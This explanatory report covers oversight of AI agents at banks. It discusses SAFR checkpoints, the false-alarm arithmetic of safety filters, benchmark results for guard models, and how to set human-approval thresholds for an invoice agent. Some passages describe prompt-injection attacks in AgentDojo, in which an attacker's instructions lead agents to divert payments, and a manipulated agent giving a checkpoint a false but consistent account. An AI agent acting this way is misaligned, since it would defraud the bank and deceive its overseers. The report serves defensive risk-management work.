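The envelope is a weak point because the agent supplies it. Boksic notes that the white paper acknowledges that a manipulated agent could submit a false but perfectly consistent account. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests to other software. Treblle, which published the article, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is still sound. For the invoice agent, the checkpoint should look up the purchase order instead of trusting the copy in the envelope.

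According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can either build SAFR into an agent, so that the agent produces the record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway suits a bank that bought its agent from a vendor and can't change how the agent works. It protects the bank only if every request goes through it, so the bank should also close any other route from the agent to the payment system.

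*FinHarness* (2026) covers safety checks that run before a financial agent acts, and compares them with a version that runs afterwards. A later check can use the action's result, which may improve its score in a test, but it comes too late to prevent an action that can't be reversed.

Lawyers differ on how much SAFR will matter. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* advises firms to assume that MAS inspectors will ask about it, because earlier Singapore AI frameworks began as voluntary work with the industry and later shaped supervision. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR does not anticipate the direction of future guidance. Banks in Singapore have good reason to compare their agents with SAFR but no duty to adopt it.

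### How a filter's errors add up

A filter that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a bank's AI systems handle a million messages a month, and 0.1% of them break a rule. A filter that detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so about 92% of its alerts would be false.

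| | Break a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged message in 12 breaks a rule. In general, the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of messages that break a rule, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. Here precision is about 8%. Raising detection from 90% to 99% lifts it only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 47%.

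Reviewing each flagged message for four minutes would take staff about 726 hours a month. If the software blocks flagged messages without review, nearly 10,000 harmless ones go unanswered. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, a Bloomberg study. If only one query in 10,000 is malicious, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one, which they consider unworkable.

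A second filter helps if it catches violations that the first one misses. Suppose the first misses 10% of violations and the second misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, so 20 of the 1,000 violations get through. But if the second filter misses every violation that the first one misses, 100 get through, as many as with the first filter alone. Two filters can miss the same violations because, for instance, neither handles a particular language well. An AI monitor and the agent it checks can also share weaknesses.

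The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of the other, and the bank stops anything that either one flags, it stops about 19,900 harmless messages instead of the 9,990 it would stop with one filter. If the bank stopped only messages that both filters flag, it would stop about 100 harmless messages, but the pair would detect only 72% of violations.

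A vendor's separate figures for two filters can't show how much their mistakes overlap. To find out, the bank can run both on the same set of known violations and count how many get past both.

### How filters perform on financial material

In published tests, many general-purpose filters have done much worse on financial material than the 90% detection and 1% false positives in this example.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested four freely available filters on 10,400 messages from exercises in which testers tried to make financial AI systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of the messages unsafe. The researchers also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag. They ran each filter with its normal settings, then again after adding descriptions of financial risks to its instructions.

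| Filter | Unsafe messages caught, normal settings | Unsafe messages caught, financial risks added | Ordinary questions flagged, normal settings | Ordinary questions flagged, financial risks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

Describing the risks made a large difference only to ShieldGemma, which then flagged a third of the ordinary questions. It caught 73% of the messages that sought partial financial advice, such as whether to buy a particular fund, while no other filter caught more than 35%. For messages involving personal data, the best filter caught 41%. The filters did even worse on the AI systems' answers, catching at most a quarter of the unsafe ones.

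The results show that adding a paragraph about finance to a filter's instructions is a poor substitute for training it on financial cases. They don't show that filters in general are ineffective, because developers had trained these filters mainly to spot content such as violence and hate speech. The study covered investment firms and their technology suppliers, so a retail bank might get different figures.

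Dou and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, used 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents to generate examples of forbidden and permitted exchanges, then trained a fairly small filter model, FinGuard, to tell them apart. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if detection and precision are both high. FinGuard scored 90 on questions and 85 on answers. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model from OpenAI, scored 74 and 64. The best scores among the general-purpose filters were 52 on questions and 73 on answers.

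A bank should not expect the same results from FinGuard in daily use. About 73% of the test questions broke a rule, and precision would be far lower in a bank where only 0.1% of messages did. The test questions also came from the same process as the training examples. When experts wrote 100 new forbidden questions based on ten documents that FinGuard had not seen, its F1 score fell to 68, meaning it caught 52 of them. After further training based on those documents, it caught 88. Because all 100 questions were forbidden, this test could not show whether the extra training caused more false alarms.

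*Poly-Guard* (2025), which includes a test based on FINRA's rules, found that filters' average false-positive rates ranged from zero to about 75%. A filter with a low rate may simply flag very little. The original Llama Guard was among the filters with no false positives, but it missed 93% of unsafe messages in the Bloomberg study.

More recent filters still raise many false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) reports results for general content in six languages. Three publicly available filters flagged between 18% and 29% of harmless items, and a filter the researchers built flagged 9.8%. Harmless test items can be trickier than everyday messages, so the rates might be lower in practice. But at 9.8%, a bank with a million messages a month, nearly all of them harmless, would have almost 98,000 false alarms a month.

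### How enforced limits perform

Researchers have had better results with enforced limits on what an agent can do. Many of them use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Some of the tasks involve banking.

*NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into rules that check each of an agent's requests before it runs. By AgentDojo's measure, the rules reduced the success rate of attacks in the banking tests to zero, from 44% for agents using one model and 47% for agents using another. However, that measure did not count some payments that attackers had diverted to payees the rules already recognised. A payee list can't stop these diversions, so the bank also needs the purchase-order comparison to check that it owes that supplier the money.

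AgentDojo's scores can also overstate how often attacks succeed, because it can count an attack as successful when the agent attempts a forbidden action but a limit on its actions blocks it. *NOMOS* reports a 10.5% attack success rate for one model in its workplace-messaging tests, even though no malicious action took effect. *FinVault* (2026) uses test environments with databases that financial agents can actually change, so a tester can check what happened to the records.

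Limits also stop legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of a strict payee list on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models. All the attacks failed even without the list, though the list did block seven requests that served the attacker. In ordinary use, the list cut the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. The drop was this large only because the test was small, but any bank with new suppliers would have the same problem.

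Policies that do more than filter tools can reduce how much legitimate work an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed about 84% of its legitimate tasks when the only defence was a filter on which tools it could use. It completed 63% under an enforced policy that tracked where data had come from, and 33% under another that restricted where information could flow. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one might complete more tasks within the rules. Even so, staff who see an agent fail at two tasks in three will press for looser rules, so a bank should measure how much a policy reduces task completion before launch.

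The bank can set the payment system to hold a new supplier's first bill for a clerk instead of refusing it. The clerk calls the supplier, confirms the account number and adds it to the file. If the bank takes on 15 suppliers a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take two and a half hours a month.

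## How does a firm decide which decisions need human approval?

A firm should have a person approve a decision when the review is likely to prevent more harm than it costs, when a mistake would be irreversible, or when the law requires it. Holding a new supplier's first invoice for a clerk to check is an easy case, because a short call may prevent the loss of the whole payment. Most of the invoice agent's other decisions are harder to classify, and a bank that sends them all to a person will tire its approvers with invoices that are nearly always correct.

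### Rating the use, then the case

Most frameworks start by assessing the AI use as a whole. The FSB's June draft asks firms to assess both materiality and risk. It defines materiality narrowly, as how much the firm's survival, critical operations and main legal duties depend on the use. Risk covers whatever could cause harm. An agent that sorts old customer files matters little to a bank's survival, but if it can open every file, it could leak or delete them all. A bank that assigned approvers by materiality alone would overlook this agent.

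The guidelines that MAS proposed before its final version of October 2026 list three factors for rating an AI's risk, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells: the impact of a failure, the complexity of the AI, and the firm's reliance on it, which depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people oversee it. Counting oversight in the rating can make a firm's reasoning circular. A lender might give its credit model a low rating because officers approve every loan, then use that rating to argue that it needs fewer officers. A firm can avoid this by assessing the risk twice, as the FSB's draft describes, first without any controls and then with them. The lender should use the first assessment to decide whether it needs approvers.

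A rating for the whole use is the same for all 3,000 of the bank's monthly invoices, so the bank needs factors that differ between invoices to decide which ones to hold. In its January 2026 framework for AI agents, IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. If the bank overpays a monthly supplier, it can deduct the money from the next bill, but money sent to a stranger's account is much harder to get back.

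Another common factor is the system's confidence in its output, usually given as a score, but the bank has to check that the scores are accurate. Of 1,000 readings scored at 99%, about ten should be wrong. If a clerk checks them and finds 40 errors, a rule that skips review at 99% will let through four times as many errors as the bank expects. Confidence scores are least reliable when a case is new. An agent that has handled only routine invoices may misread a handwritten bill and still give its reading a high score, so the bank needs a separate rule that sends unfamiliar cases to a person.

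### Writing an approval trigger

Under the FSB's final text of October 2026, firms should define specific conditions that make human approval compulsory, based on the risks of each application, InfoCom reports. According to La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos*, banks may also have to ban agents from some actions, such as those that would exceed the bank's risk appetite.

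If an approver should never allow an action, banning it is better than requiring approval. For example, if the invoice agent could ask to change a supplier's bank details, a tired approver might allow it.

The FSB's draft suggested requiring human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. A developer needs a definition of "high-risk" to program the first condition. The table shows conditions the bank might write for its invoice agent.

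| Factor | What sends the case to a person |
|---|---|
| Materiality | Payments for one invoice add up to more than €500 |
| Reversibility | The money would go to a country from which the bank has rarely recovered a mistaken payment |
| Autonomy | The agent has picked the purchase order itself because the invoice does not name one |
| Confidence | The score for the amount or the account number is below 98% |
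| Novelty | The supplier has never billed the bank before, or the bill is more than twice its usual size |
| Customer impact | The agent proposes to reject a bill for a service that customers depend on, such as cash-machine repairs |

The bank also has to write down what happens next. For example, the rule might read, "The payment system holds the draft until a clerk who did not set up the supplier has checked it against the original invoice and approved it. If nobody has decided after one working day, the system alerts the head of payments and keeps holding the draft."

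In this version, the payment system tests the conditions and takes only one figure from the agent, the confidence score. An agent can misread an invoice without detecting the error, so a bank should not rely on the agent to decide when to seek approval.

Each extra condition increases the number of invoices that need human approval. If each of the six conditions applies to 5% of invoices, independently of the others, about 26% of invoices will need approval.

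### A break-even calculation

The €500 limit is a guess, and a simple rule can test it. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong decision goes through, *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *R* is the cost of the review and the delay.

The following figures are invented. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong and the approver catches 60% of the errors. Each review costs €9, made up of €6 for the clerk's time and €3 for the delay. The break-even loss is

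*L* = *R* ÷ (*p* × *c*) = 9 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6) = €3,000

If a mistake would cost €10,000, a review prevents €30 of losses on average and costs €9. If the mistake would cost €500, the same €9 review prevents only €1.50 on average. The table gives the break-even loss for other error rates and other approvers.

| Agent's error rate | Approver catches 20% | Approver catches 60% | Approver catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
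| 0.1% | €45,000 | €15,000 | €10,000 |
| 0.5% | €9,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| 2% | €2,250 | €750 | €500 |

If a mistake costs the bank the whole payment, the €500 limit is right only if the agent makes mistakes fairly often and the approvers catch almost all of them. With the original figures, the bank reviews many bills that are not worth checking.

The rule recommends fewer reviews when the approver is worse. The arithmetic is correct, but it could mislead a manager. At a 0.5% error rate, a possible loss of €9,000 has an expected cost of €45. An approver who catches 20% of errors reduces that by €9, which just covers the cost of the review, and €36 of expected loss remains. The bank should look for a better control, such as a stricter comparison with the purchase order, or find out why the approver misses so many errors. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and the bank could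 estimate *c* by planting known errors in the queue.

The loss may also be much smaller than the payment. If the bank usually recovers 80% of a mistaken payment from a long-standing supplier, a €15,000 payment puts €3,000 at risk, so approval should start at €15,000 for those suppliers. If the bank would recover nothing from an account, approval should start at €3,000.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the approver wrongly holds 2% of correct payments, and each mistaken hold costs €50 in phone calls and late fees, the average review costs about €1 more, which raises the break-even loss to about €3,330.

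### Where the calculation fails

The bank rarely knows *p*. Suppose it has checked 300 payments in full and found no mistakes. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would lower the break-even loss from €3,000 to €1,500. An average can also hide riskier groups of payments. If the agent gets 4% of new suppliers' bills wrong, the break-even loss for those bills is €375. A bank with little evidence should assume a high error rate and raise the limit as it learns more.

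The rule works poorly for very large losses because it considers only the average loss. Suppose a faulty instruction has a one in 100 million chance of costing the bank €200 million. The expected loss is €2, and a €9 review would prevent only €1.20 of it, so under the rule the bank would skip the review. But a bank with €150 million of capital would not survive the loss, so an average over many such payments is of little use to it. The bank would also need to observe about 300 million payments to confirm odds that small. A better control here is a cap that blocks €200 million payments, with human approval required for any payment near the cap.

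Losses on small payments can add up to more than the bank will tolerate. Suppose 1,200 bills a month are between €500 and €3,000, with an average of €1,400, and the bank recovers nothing when it pays one wrongly. Reviewing them costs €10,800 a month and prevents about €5,040 of losses, so under the rule the bank would stop reviewing them. Yearly losses on these bills would then rise from about €40,000 to €100,800, more than the €100,000 the board will accept from all mistaken payments by AI. The board may agree to the higher losses, since the bank would save €5,760 a month overall, but the head of payments should not make that choice for it.

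The rule also treats each payment separately, although one fault can affect hundreds. If a software update raises the error rate to 20%, the break-even loss falls to €75 and almost every bill needs a review until someone fixes the software. A limit on running totals helps with both problems. For example, the payment system might require approval once a supplier has received €5,000 in 30 days without anyone reviewing its bills.

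Some harm cannot sensibly be measured in money. If an insurer's AI wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, paying a year later will not restore the patient's health. For serious and permanent harm to a customer, it is better to require approval without doing the calculation. Firms also tend to count only their own losses. A lender that wrongly refuses a €12,000 loan might lose €900 in interest, while the applicant might lose a business. Adding the customer's loss to *L* makes the rule fairer, but the lender has to estimate that loss and seldom sees it.

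A firm must also meet its legal duties, whatever the result of the calculation. A British lender must arrange human intervention when a customer contests a significant automated refusal, even if each review costs the lender £18 and saves it £5. The firm should therefore use the rule only where human review is legally optional.

### What banks do in practice

Singapore has the most detailed collection of bank practice. In March 2026 MAS announced an AI risk management toolkit from Project MindForge, a consortium of financial firms and other companies. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the toolkit contains a handbook of practical guidance and a supplement of case studies on what firms have learned. The handbook first covers how to find and rate a firm's AI uses, then controls throughout each system's life. The consortium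 had already written a version for executives with 17 considerations, including who is responsible for overseeing AI, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes how one bank applies this approach. The bank checks each proposed use against legal, security and ethical requirements, rates its materiality, and records every AI model in a central register. It launched its in-house coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls. A phased launch suits the break-even rule because the bank can measure the error rate on a small group of users before it decides how much review everyone else needs. If a vendor later changes a model, the bank can use the register to find every use that depends on it and review the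 approval limits for each.

In the FSB's draft, one bank has analysts approve its agent's fraud-detection rules. This is a good place for human approval because one rule may affect thousands of payments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of the agent's rules are faulty and that a faulty rule costs €20,000 in blocked payments and complaints before anyone corrects it. An analyst who catches 60% of faulty rules prevents an average of €600 in losses per rule reviewed, for perhaps €100 of work. Reviewing the blocked payments one at a time would cost far more and come too late for the customer trying to pay. A bank should look in its other systems for points where one approval settles many later decisions.

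### What oversight costs

McKinsey estimates that oversight makes up 70% to 75% of an AI customer service agent's variable running costs. McKinsey advises banks on adopting AI, and MongoDB, whose executive Wei You Pan quoted the estimate, sells database software for AI. Both companies may gain if banks automate more, though that does not make the estimate wrong. The estimate covers one type of agent and excludes fixed costs such as building the system, so it does not represent an average for all of a bank's AI.

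A high share also doesn't show that oversight is wasteful. Suppose each customer conversation costs €0.30 in computing and €0.80 in oversight, which makes oversight 73% of the total. If the computing cost falls to €0.10, the share rises to 89%, although the bank pays the same for oversight. Oversight is worth having if it prevents more than €0.80 of harm per conversation. If it stops one mistake in every 40 conversations, and each would have cost €40 to put right, it prevents €1 of harm per conversation.

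Approvers' attention may be the scarcest resource. The invoice agent sends 2,100 drafts a month for approval, which take 350 hours at ten minutes each. If the bank stopped reviewing the 1,200 bills between €500 and €3,000, it would free 200 hours. It could save half of that time and spend the rest on the other 900 drafts, raising the time for each from ten minutes to nearly 17. Approvers would have time to read the contract as well as the invoice on the payments where a mistake costs most.

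### When to tighten and when to relax

A firm should add approvals more readily than it removes them, because an unnecessary review costs a few euros and a missing one may cost thousands. The FSB's draft suggests more intensive oversight when tests give poor results, and stricter approval for certain actions when an outside supplier will not explain enough about its AI. It treats both mostly as temporary, until the firm fixes the underlying problem.

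Changes to the agent are an equally good reason to tighten approval, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the bank's old measurements no longer apply. Changes in the agent's work matter too, and the draft recommends a fresh assessment when a bank extends AI from less important operations to critical ones, as banks often do. If the invoice agent starts handling bills from a company the bank has just bought, full approval should return for those bills.

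The bank can relax oversight in steps. It might first raise the limit from €500 to €1,000 for suppliers with at least two years of correct bills, wait three months, and then consider €2,000. Each step puts a limited amount at risk and gives the bank evidence for deciding whether to take the next one.

### Evidence for removing a checkpoint

Before a bank stops reviewing a type of invoice, it needs to know the agent's own error rate on those invoices, which it can estimate from a blind second review of a sample. A low number of wrong payments isn't enough, because it reflects the combined performance of the agent and the approvers. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.5%, the bank needs a sample of about 600 invoices with no mistakes, or about 950 with one. An agent whose true rate is 0.5% will usually fail this test, so an agent needs a considerably lower rate to have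 a good chance of passing.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in how firms assess AI, told the FSB what evidence a firm could keep for a high-risk use, including the versions of the model, the prompts, the tools and permissions, and the points where a person must approve. With these records, a bank can tell whether six months of good results came from the model it uses now or from one the vendor has since replaced.

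The bank should then study what the approvers caught. At 1,200 bills a month and a 0.5% error rate, six months of bills would contain about 36 mistakes, and approvers who catch 60% would have found about 22. Suppose 15 of those were amounts that did not match the order, which a tighter matching rule would have stopped. The other seven were bills for unfinished work, which the approvers found by calling the branch. The bank can program the matching rule and test it before removing the checkpoint. It also needs to replace the phone calls, perhaps with a signed record of the work, or decide to accept those losses.

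A checkpoint can deter fraud even if it never catches any. If a dishonest supplier learns that nobody reads bills under €3,000, it may start to send false ones for €2,900. The error rate that justified removing the checkpoint may therefore rise after it is removed. The bank can limit this by reviewing a random 5% of the released bills before payment, which is 60 bills a month at a cost of €540. If a supplier sends ten false bills, there is about a 40% chance that an approver will see at least one of them.

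The random sample can also show when to restore full approval. The bank might do so after any month in which the approvers find two or more errors among the 60 sampled bills. If they caught every error in the sample and the agent's error rate stayed at 0.5%, the bank would restore full approval by chance about once in 27 months. If the rate rose to 5%, the sample would contain enough errors to restore it in about four months out of five. Approvers who miss some errors would reach the threshold less often, so the most careful ones should check the sample.
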